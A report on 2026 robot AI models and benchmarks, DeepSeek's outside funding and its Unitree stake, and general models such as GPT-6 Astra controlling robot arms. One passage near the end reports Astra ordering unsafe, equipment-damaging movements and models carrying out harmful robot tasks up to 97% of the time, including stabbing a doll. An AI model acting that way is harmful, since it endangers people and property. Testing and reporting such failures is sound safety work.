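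**Human video** is cheap and varied, but it shows a hand instead of a gripper and does not record joint angles or forces. The DreamZero result suggests that small amounts can help a model already trained to control a robot. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models gain the ability to learn from human video as they get larger.

**Simulation** lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once without breaking anything. People first have to build the virtual scenes. Simulators also imitate friction, soft materials and contact between objects imperfectly, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. This problem is usually smaller for walking and balance than for handling cloth or fitting parts together.

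**Reinforcement learning on real robots** lets a robot improve through its own attempts. It can teach a robot to work faster or recover from errors, which tidy human demonstrations seldom show. The attempts take place in real time, wear out the hardware and require a way to judge success. Physical Intelligence used this method to train specialist versions of an earlier model, π*0.6, to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. It then used recordings of those specialists to train π0.7. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a faster version of the method for precise work.

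A lack of data usually limits progress, but more hours of it are not enough. Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new tasks. Poor equipment can also spoil good data. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), on a model for AgiBot's robots, warns that engineers tend to blame the model when the cause may be the hardware or how people collected the data.

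Winverse can start from free, downloadable models such as π0 and OpenVLA, but it still has to obtain robot data. World models may appeal to a young company partly for this reason, because they can learn much of what they need from ordinary video. No report has said that this is Winverse's plan.

### π0.7

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a robot model from 2026. Physical Intelligence released the model in April. It has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a vision-language model (VLM) backbone, and receives images from up to four cameras, including a few taken in the preceding seconds.

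Its main novelty is the information attached to each training example. Developers often discard clumsy recordings, because a model that learns from both good and bad examples tends to imitate a mixture of them. Physical Intelligence kept them and labelled every recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When using the model, the developers ask it for a fast performance with quality 5 and no mistakes.

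To test this, the team sorted its recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed. It used the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and then all of them, each time training one model with the labels and one without. With labels, the models kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding poor recordings could make the results worse.

The other tests covered progressively less familiar situations:

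- **Familiar tasks:** on espresso making, laundry and box building, the single general model performed about as well as the specialists that had used reinforcement learning. It completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did.
- **New rooms:** in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, the robot had to follow series of three to six instructions. π0.7 carried out clearly more of them than π0.5 and π0.6.
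- **Instructions that contradict habit:** in the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Asked to do the reverse, older models mostly repeated what they had learned, while π0.7 did much better.
- **A new robot:** the team had recorded laundry folding mainly on small, light arms, and never on a pair of large industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts.

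For comparison, the team asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts by steering the same large arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, almost exactly the model's rate. This is impressive evidence that a skill can move between robots, but it does not show that the model folds shirts as well as a practised person. The operators were folding shirts with these arms for the first time, and people fold shirts far more easily by hand.

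Long, unfamiliar tasks were much harder. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction. It succeeded when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". The team then used records of this coaching to train a second model to give the instructions, without any new recordings of robot movements. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as with a human coach.

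Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that "new" is hard to define, because the training data is so large that it may contain similar actions nobody has noticed.

### Chinese models of 2026

Developers usually train a general VLA further on the test tasks and report only the final result, which doesn't show whether the general model could control a robot at all or was merely a good starting point. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, from the Chinese start-up X Square, therefore tests the general model directly on real robots. The model has 4 billion parameters and learned from more than a million recordings of over 20 types of robot. After further training on 15 real-robot tasks, it completed 60.5% of the steps on average, a higher average than π0.5.

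Three more models followed in the autumn, according to 证券时报. Unitree released an upgraded UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 in September and said it led the world's open models in seven evaluations. In October AgiBot introduced GO-3 Preview for physical work and a separate model for conversation and facial expressions. X Square's WALL-OSS-1.0 appeared at the end of November and is meant to handle unfamiliar objects and tasks without new demonstrations. These descriptions are based on the companies' announcements and include no success rates on real robots, so they do not show whether any of the three matches π0.7.

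### Independent tests and common failures

Almost all the results above come from the companies or research teams that built the models. Developers choose the tasks, robots and competing models, and they know best how to set up their own models. Tencent's comparison of its model with π0.5 has the same weakness.

Public benchmarks partly solve this problem by testing every model on the same tasks, and the scores are much lower. On 1 December 2026, the leading model on RoboDojo-Sim, a benchmark in simulation, had an average success rate of 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). On another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, π0.5 scored 20.5%, according to a company that sells a compressed version of the model, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. These scores are not directly comparable with results from real kitchens, because the tasks may be harder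 and a model that learned from real cameras may do badly with simulated images. Still, they suggest that success rates of 80% or 90% depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

New objects and surroundings still often cause robots to fail. Spirit AI, a Chinese robot start-up, claimed a 90% success rate in September 2026, but only for simple tasks in tidy living rooms. According to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026), Spirit AI's chief scientist, Gao Yang, called the brain the weakest part of a robot. He expected robots to be attempting a wide range of spoken requests by mid-2027.

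Fine insertion, such as pushing a plug into a socket, requires precision. An error of a few millimetres is harmless when a robot puts down a cup, but it stops a plug from going in. The gripper may also block the camera's view during insertion. Robots can succeed after practice on the particular task, as in Tencent's packing test. General models are less reliable without that practice, which is one reason for the interest in reinforcement learning.

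Small risks of failure add up over a long task. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Memory and the ability to recover from errors both help, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence demonstrated a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. In factories, where robots repeat the same task many times, a 99% success rate still means about ten failures per thousand repetitions. *Habilis-β* (2026) notes that general models can struggle to stay fast and stable over long industrial runs.

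Even the leading companies still expect customers to adapt their models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published the day after the Winverse report, offered the company's newest models over the internet. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, train the model further on them, then use the result. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, quoted the company as acknowledging that "real-world robotic applications are not easy." Winverse would therefore be entering a field where competitors are several years ahead in data and testing, but where no one has yet built a robot brain that works reliably in any home or factory.

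## DeepSeek's outside funding and its stake in Unitree, 2023 to autumn 2026

After three years without outside money, DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion) in two rounds between June and November 2026. Liang Wenfeng personally contributed 20 billion yuan of that. In August, DeepSeek also bought a small stake in the robot maker Unitree.

### Money from High-Flyer

When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, he ruled out both outside funding and any dilution of existing owners' stakes. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the computing instead, according to 小饭桌's *梁文锋开始花钱了* (2026). High-Flyer had spent 200 million yuan on its first AI computing cluster in 2019 and 1 billion yuan on a second in 2021, which made it one of the few Chinese companies with 10,000 AI chips. In 2025 High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% and it earned more than 5 billion yuan in revenue, some of which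 Liang spent on more chips.

Liang thought that venture capitalists had to make money for their own backers and would therefore want different things than he did. As late as 2024, he told an interviewer that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). He was also reluctant to invest in others. 小饭桌 relays a report that he once hired two people to look for investments, and they considered drones, smart devices and business software but invested in nothing.

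### Departures and the price of an option

Liang changed his mind in spring 2026, when other companies were hiring away his researchers. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, published in late April, named nearly 300 contributors and marked ten as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of the company's first large language model, had gone to Tencent. Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, had joined ByteDance, and Luo Fuli had moved to Xiaomi. 小饭桌 also names Ruan Chong, who went to the self-driving company DeepRoute, and Wei Haoran, who went to Baidu.

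Ten people are only about 3% of the list, but several had led important work on basic language models, reasoning, reading text in images, and combining images with language.

DeepSeek's staff held options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An option is valuable only if the shares are worth more than that price, and no outsider had ever bought DeepSeek shares. A researcher with an offer from a large company therefore had to compare a known salary with an option of unknown value. Selling shares to investors would set a market price. 虎嗅网, citing CNBC, reports that DeepSeek decided to raise money only after important staff had left. Liang told investors in May that the new funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing people, because staff now held valuable options.

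Computing costs were the other reason DeepSeek raised outside money. It was planning its own data centres, which High-Flyer could hardly have paid for alone. The first round raised about ten times High-Flyer's 2025 revenue.

### The first outside round, June 2026

DeepSeek's funding round grew quickly. In April it was rumoured to be at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the rumoured valuation had doubled within three weeks. Investors signed at the end of May, and the round closed on 16 June, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion).

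| Investor | Approximate sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and related funds | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley and Shixiang | 1.5 each |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

These figures come from 虎嗅网 and add up to 51 billion. The state fund supplied only about 2% of the money, although Fortune had written in May that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government. Liang supplied 39%. Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that his contribution would let him keep directing the company.

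DeepSeek has never published the price. The best evidence comes from Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had put money into a fund that invested in DeepSeek. Reuters reported on 16 July that, according to Korrun's stock-exchange filing, the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%. The valuation follows from a single division:

- 2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 ≈ 350.9 billion yuan ($51.8 billion)

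Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats this as the post-money valuation. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) gives more than 330 billion yuan, while a source told Jiang and Chen that the post-money valuation was about 400 billion. 虎嗅网 treats 350 billion as the pre-money valuation, which also implies a post-money valuation of about 400 billion.

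The company register supports Caixin's account. In July, the register listed the state fund as holding 0.28% of DeepSeek, for which the fund had paid about 980 million yuan. That again implies a total valuation of 350 billion yuan. At a post-money valuation of 400 billion, Korrun's fund would have received only about 0.73% for its 2.9 billion yuan.

### How Liang kept control

Most of the investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than owning DeepSeek shares directly. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply the money and receive the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions.

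Tencent's investment shows how it works:

1. Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into the partnership, roughly a third of the partnership's money.
2. The partnership bought 8.52% of DeepSeek and became the registered shareholder.
3. Tencent's third of that holding gives it the financial benefit of about 2.8% of DeepSeek.
4. When shareholders vote, Liang casts the votes for the whole 8.52%.

The partners also agreed to keep their money in for five years. In return they receive financial information and priority in later rounds, according to TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round*. The state fund, by contrast, bought its shares directly, can vote and has no lock-up, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, citing The Information.

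Sources disagree about Liang's control of DeepSeek. 旧叔 (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek 站在了 IPO 门前* that every outside investor holds its shares through a partnership, without votes, and that Liang controls about 84% of the equity. The state fund is an exception to the first claim. The second is probably compatible with 虎嗅网's figure of "more than 75%", which covers the shares Liang owns himself, directly and through another company. Adding the partnership's 8.52% brings the total to about 84%.

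### What Liang told investors in May 2026

Liang explained his plans to the investors in a four-hour online meeting in May. The host asked them not to record it or pass on figures, but a PDF presented as a full transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July, according to The Low Down. The Chinese transcript opens with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. It also has garbled passages typical of automatic speech recognition.

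Even so, the transcript is probably genuine. In June, before the transcript appeared, a source told Jiang and Chen about a meeting where Liang said he cared only about work that makes AI models more intelligent, which is also the transcript's main theme. DeepSeek also paused its second funding round after the PDF spread, which would have been a strange response to a fake.

#### The stages to general AI

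DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Liang described the way there as a staircase in which each step uses the ones below it:

1. **Language models** are the base.
2. **Chain of thought**, the step of 2025, has a model write out its reasoning before it answers.
3. **Agents**, the step of 2026, carry out tasks by themselves over many actions.
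4. **Continual learning** would let a model keep learning on the job. Liang compared it to a new employee who needs two months to get to know a company. Current models do not have those two months of experience, so users have to explain everything to them each time.
5. **Self-improvement** would let a model develop its own successor. Liang expected this to be a long, gradual process, although people often call it a "singularity".
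6. **Embodied AI** could do housework and care for old people.

Press summaries list the stages differently, perhaps because Liang did too. He once named only the last three stages, and another time he followed continual learning with models that generate their own questions. He put embodied AI last whenever he included it.

Liang argued for waiting to build robot AI until a model could improve itself, because that model would then do most of the work. Building it now would take a great deal of data and human labour. When an investor returned to the subject, Liang said that embodied AI was probably DeepSeek's natural end point, because people need food, clothing and housing more than they need computers.

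The argument depends on stages 4 and 5 arriving first. Liang admitted that nobody had found a good method for continual learning. If finding one takes many years, a company that waits for it could fall far behind those already collecting robot data.

#### World models

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would not work on world models for now. He thought they had little to do with the upper limit of a model's intelligence at this stage, and said the same of 3D and video generation. He called video generation a good business but not a step towards AGI. He also thought people used the term "world model" too loosely, and stressed that this was only DeepSeek's own judgement.

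Liang was happy for others to work on these subjects and said DeepSeek would gladly help them if it had the time, but he did not mention buying shares in such companies. He had put embodied AI last in his plan and left out world models. Hu Han later named those two fields as his direction, so a company like Winverse would do work that DeepSeek had decided not to do itself.

#### Restraint

Liang called his business strategy "restraint" (克制). He argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that any company trying to keep most of that would lose to a rival content with less. But a company that took too little could not survive, so he aimed for what he called a reasonable profit.

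DeepSeek priced access to its models so that a new server would pay for itself in about ten months and bring in about six times its cost over five years. Liang said he could have doubled the price and lost few customers. DeepSeek also released its models for free, did not spend heavily to keep the users who arrived in early 2025, and left most applications to other companies.

DeepSeek had held its prices down, but in early August it warned customers of a significant increase, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek made AI cheap. Now it is raising $8bn and buying robots*.

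#### Keeping the team

A stable team was the one interest Liang would not compromise on. He said that if nobody left, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI, and any setback would only delay it. He also said that DeepSeek lost fewer people than its competitors did.

Liang said that money and resources were not a problem, but later in the same meeting he called computing power the main gap between DeepSeek and American companies. DeepSeek then had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had only just arrived. He hoped to spend all the money from the round on chips within six months but doubted that he could find enough to buy.

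### The second round, July to November 2026

DeepSeek began raising more money within weeks of closing the first round. The reported target rose several times:

- **Mid-July:** DeepSeek sought at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to a Bloomberg article that Fortune (2026) carried.
- **Late July:** it paused the talks after the transcript spread. Some investors had expected to sign within days.
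- **Early August:** it restarted them with a target of 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026).
- **Early October:** it was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026).
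- **22 October:** Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported that the round was complete, at about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion.
- **30 October:** The Information put the total at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's valuation at 615.5 billion, as relayed in 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026).
- **17 November:** the new shareholding appeared in the company register.

Some accounts say the round doubled its August target, while 虎嗅网 says it grew tenfold from the July target. DeepSeek's pre-money valuation hardly changed after August. Subtracting the new money from The Information's valuation gives 510 billion yuan, close to the 500 billion DeepSeek had been asking. DoNews's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), also citing The Information, says DeepSeek raised more because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

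DeepSeek has not confirmed The Information's figures, but they are consistent with the register. By those figures, the new investors would own 17.1% of the company (105.5 ÷ 615.5). TMTPost's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026) reports that a new partnership with 31 investors holds 17.265%.

DeepSeek's two largest outside backers, Tencent (Hu's former employer) and the CATL group, each put in about 10 billion yuan. State-owned investors, among them China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) lists Long-Z, the other named investor in Winverse, with about 2.87% of the partnership, which corresponds to roughly 3 billion yuan. Long-Z therefore has much more money in DeepSeek than it could have put into Winverse's seed round.

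The second-round investors have no votes either, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as the new partnership's general partner. That company's share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined, but it still makes the decisions.

The round may have increased Liang's share of the votes. If he owned 75% of DeepSeek before the round and bought no more shares, the new shares would have reduced his own stake to about 62%. But he also casts the votes of both partnerships, so his total share of the votes would have risen from about 84% to about 86%.

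#### Plans for the money

DeepSeek has not published a budget, but press reports agree that most of the money will go into computing. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported plans to add about 1 gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large power station. 虎嗅网 describes a data centre of that size in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. In September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for each chip, so the chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan.

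Chip supply may be a bigger obstacle than money. Liang told investors in May that Huawei could offer DeepSeek only about 16,000 chips, and that it took four of them to match one of Nvidia's.

小饭桌 also relays a report that the extra money could let DeepSeek invest in start-ups. DeepSeek's part of the Winverse seed round was probably less than $40 million, a sum equal to about 0.25% of the $15.8 billion DeepSeek raised in its own second round.

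#### The planned listing

DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies. 虎嗅网 reported in October that the company could apply by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. The Wall Street Journal expected a listing early that year, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). In September DeepSeek hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, as chief financial officer. The investment bank CITIC Securities is preparing the listing, according to a source whom 郑 cites.

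The listing would offer shares in a fast-growing company that still loses money. From January to July 2026, DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan, ten times its total for 2025, and a net loss of about 715 million yuan. By September its sales had reached an annual rate of about $1 billion.

### The Unitree purchase, August 2026

DeepSeek bought its Unitree shares through a strategic placement, in which a company that is going public reserves some of its new shares for chosen investors. Unitree's offering notice of 31 July announced such a placement as part of its listing on the STAR Market. DeepSeek received 933,399 shares at the issue price of 150.80 yuan:

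- 933,399 × 150.80 yuan ≈ 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million)

DeepSeek may not sell the shares for 36 months. Trading began on 19 August 2026, so the restriction should last until about August 2029.

#### 2.31% or 0.23%

Reports describe the size of the stake in two ways. Unitree issued 40.45 million new shares in the listing, according to TechNode. 董 and 任 (2026), in *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*, valued the whole company at about 61 billion yuan at the issue price, which corresponds to about 404.5 million shares. This gives two percentages:

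- share of the new shares: 933,399 ÷ 40.45 million ≈ 2.31%
- share of the whole company: 933,399 ÷ 404.5 million ≈ 0.23%

The new shares were a tenth of the company, so DeepSeek's stake in Unitree is a tenth of its share of the new issue. DeepSeek does not own 2% of Unitree, which would have cost about 1.2 billion yuan at the issue price, more than eight times what it paid.

Baptista and Dina both describe the 2.31% as DeepSeek's portion of the strategic placement. This is also wrong. The placement was only part of the 40.45 million new shares, so DeepSeek's portion of it must have been larger than 2.31%.

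#### The paper gain

Unitree's shares closed their first day at 845 yuan, 460% above the issue price. 小饭桌 calculated that DeepSeek's stake had gained about 648 million yuan. The share price then fell by more than half and later recovered most of the loss. The table applies 小饭桌's calculation to later prices from 董 and 任 and from two articles on the financial site 东方财富网, *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍* (2026) and *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026).

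| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Value of the stake (million yuan) | Gain (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August, close | 845.00 | 789 | 648 |
| 18 September, close | 514.98 | 481 | 340 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 377 | 236 |
| 30 November, during trading | 818.25 | 764 | 623 |

Even at its lowest, the stake was worth more than two and a half times what DeepSeek had paid. But DeepSeek cannot take the profit before 2029, and a share price that can double in less than a month is hard to predict that far ahead.

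#### The agreement with Unitree

The two companies also signed a memorandum on jointly developing AI models for humanoid robots. DeepSeek would contribute its knowledge of AI models, and Unitree its knowledge of mechanics and motion control. Unitree would favour DeepSeek when buying model training and technical services, and DeepSeek would favour Unitree when buying robots or trying out uses for embodied AI. These preferences apply "under equal conditions", so neither company has to accept a worse offer from the other. Both can still work with competitors.

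The agreement is weaker evidence of joint work than it may seem. According to TechNode, Unitree chose its strategic investors partly for possible cooperation on AI and robots, so any company that wanted shares had a good reason to promise cooperation. The purchase was also small for DeepSeek, at about 0.3% of the money it raised in its first funding round. The investment fits Liang's plan of leaving robots until last while staying in touch with a company that makes them.

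Baptista pointed out that Unitree could supply DeepSeek with robots and data from the physical world, whereas DeepSeek's strength lay in language. A robot's AI needs vision, but in August 2026 DeepSeek's main commercial model still could not process images, and its vision-language models were separate research projects. In April one of its researchers had published a project on visual reasoning and soon withdrawn it without explanation. Liang had told investors that later versions of V4 would handle images, but he regarded vision as a component of intelligence, not its core.

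## General-purpose AI models on robot arms, September 2026

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, controlled robot arms well enough to make people ask whether robots need specialised models at all. OpenAI released it on 3 September and promoted it for computer use, software engineering and science in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Within days, outsiders had connected it to robots.

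### The Robocurve test

The best-known result came from Robocurve, a start-up that measures how well AI models and robots carry out real-world tasks. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Robocurve's founders describe it as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) that publishes its work as open source.

Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra use a real robot arm to put a red block into a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts (95%), according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). 小饭桌 reported a 40% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, or 8 successes if it also had 20 attempts. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (2026) put the cost per run at $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Fable.

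Astra did much worse at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot, succeeding in only 2 of 20 attempts. Blanco reports that Fable also failed at fine work.

Twenty attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. If a model's true rate is p, the chance that it succeeds at least 19 times in 20 is:

- p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p)

For p = 0.75 this is 0.003 + 0.021 = 0.024, so a model that fails a quarter of the time would do at least as well as Astra in about one in 40 tests. At the other extreme, a model that fails once in 800 attempts would have at least one failure in 20 about equally often. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate therefore runs from about 75%, which would be useless in a factory, to 99.9%.

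For 8 successes in 20, the interval is 19% to 64%. The two intervals do not overlap, so Astra was almost certainly better than Fable at this task. The interval for the puzzle piece is 1% to 32%, so it was clearly much harder for Astra than the block.

More attempts would narrow these intervals but would not show how well Astra performs other tasks. The red block is rigid and easy to see, and the bowl is wide enough to allow an error of a centimetre or two. The task does not involve soft or moving objects, two-handed work or a long series of steps.

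### How a general model controls an arm

Language models had helped to control robots before Astra. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a job into steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, but other software had to produce the movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Vision-language-action models (VLAs) later learned to produce the movements from robot recordings. Astra also chose each movement itself, but none of its testers had trained it on recordings of their robots.

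Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe one way to do this in detail, for a simulated robot with two arms:

1. The model receives an instruction, a description of the robot and three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist. It also receives the position and angle of each gripper as numbers. It gets no measurements of depth, so it has to judge distances from the images.
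2. It replies with a function call, which is a command in a fixed format that other software can carry out. The call gives a target for one or both grippers, for example a height of 0.85 metres with the gripper open, and a short note explaining the move. The only other call available is to give up.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target. If it can't, the model gets an error message and chooses again. If it can, the software works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there (a calculation called inverse kinematics) and moves the arm.
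4. The model receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target, for example 20 millimetres. It can then correct the position, close the gripper or try another approach.
5. The cycle repeats up to 100 times. The simulator decides whether the task has succeeded.

The model has no ready-made command for picking something up, so it has to work out the approach, the grip and the lift. According to 机器之心, Astra also supplied gripper positions in the September demonstrations, while inverse kinematics calculated the joint positions.

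A model can also write a program that controls the robot. In an example from *Task orchestration*, a Google guide for developers, a model puts a blue block into an orange bowl by calling one function that moves the arm and another that opens or closes the gripper. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to play a piano with two simulated hands. The program sent a set of 45 joint commands 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could have chosen each set itself. Astra improved the program between attempts.

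Both methods depend on feedback. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an experiment that removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In a separate test, a model with no record of its earlier actions picked up a block but repeated a failed attempt to put it down.

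### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra 50 times on each of the 42 simulated table-top tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. Its average success rate was 22.5%, higher than any of the 40 specialised models on the public ranking, the best of which was DM0.5.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
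| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra was good at understanding what to do but poor at delicate movement. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model reached 5%. It never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, while DM0.5 did so in 59% of attempts. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it descriptions of the tasks and their scoring that the specialised models did not receive.

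Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, evidently based on the model family that Hu Han supervised, came seventh with 8.8%, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with 6.9%. Astra scored much higher than both, and the gap in this test can't be explained by Astra having seen more of the two companies' kind of robot data.

Most general models could not do this. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, although both used the same software to move the arms. DeepSeek therefore had no comparable ability of its own in September. Anthropic's models had also performed poorly shortly before. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in July on several robot bodies, including an arm and a real robot dog. Zhang and colleagues note that on one set of 40 arm tasks, the models completed at most 5.5%.

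By 19 October the Chinese start-up Manifold AI had overtaken Astra on a version of the RoboDojo benchmark for AI agents, scoring 46.58 to Astra's 28.97, according to Leiphone's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. On another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra 75.99%. 新智元 reports that four leading general models did worse than a specialised model, Paimon, at actions such as opening doors and pouring.

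### Tests from October to December 2026

In October Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, published a first evaluation with real robot arms, and in November it published one with a simulated humanoid. In the second test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model could practise a task five times and keep its notes and code before facing ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and fully succeeded in 43.

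The results varied widely between tasks. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But together the models put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

General-purpose models also improved quickly on real robots. XDOF, which supplies robot infrastructure, tested each model on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Other models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 earlier attempts. With 480 attempts per model, the improvement is too large to be explained by chance.

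*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared different ways of using Astra on one real two-armed robot. When Astra chose the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only pick from a list of ready-made movements, it reached just 25% on an easier test, which suggests that a fixed list can limit a capable model.

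Robots' Last Exam, a new benchmark based on workplaces, includes making milk tea, brewing coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored zero on its physical tasks, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Safety is another problem. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. Robocurve later tested whether models would use a robot arm to do harm. Leong (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that leading models carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time and that Astra stabbed a doll 17 times. Robot owners would need safeguards against both clumsy movements and harmful instructions.

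### Delay and cost

Williams found that Astra often takes several seconds to work out each movement. This delay hardly matters when handling a block on a table, but it is too long to catch a falling cup. When someone let Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, which required 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds, according to 机器之心. π0 computes one second of movement in less than a tenth of a second.

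The price depends heavily on the task. A run cost about $1 in Robocurve's test and about $5 in Toropov's. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. A single attempt takes three minutes and costs about $11.50, so a higher success rate would cut the cost of a completed task even if the model's price stayed the same.

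Combining a general model with a specialised one can also save money. The robot company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra corrected mistakes about the goal and moved the gripper into a good starting position, and the specialised model π0.5 then carried out the movement. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 attempts with each method, Astra used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt with help from a specialised model and 22.6 million without it.

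### Teaching a small model

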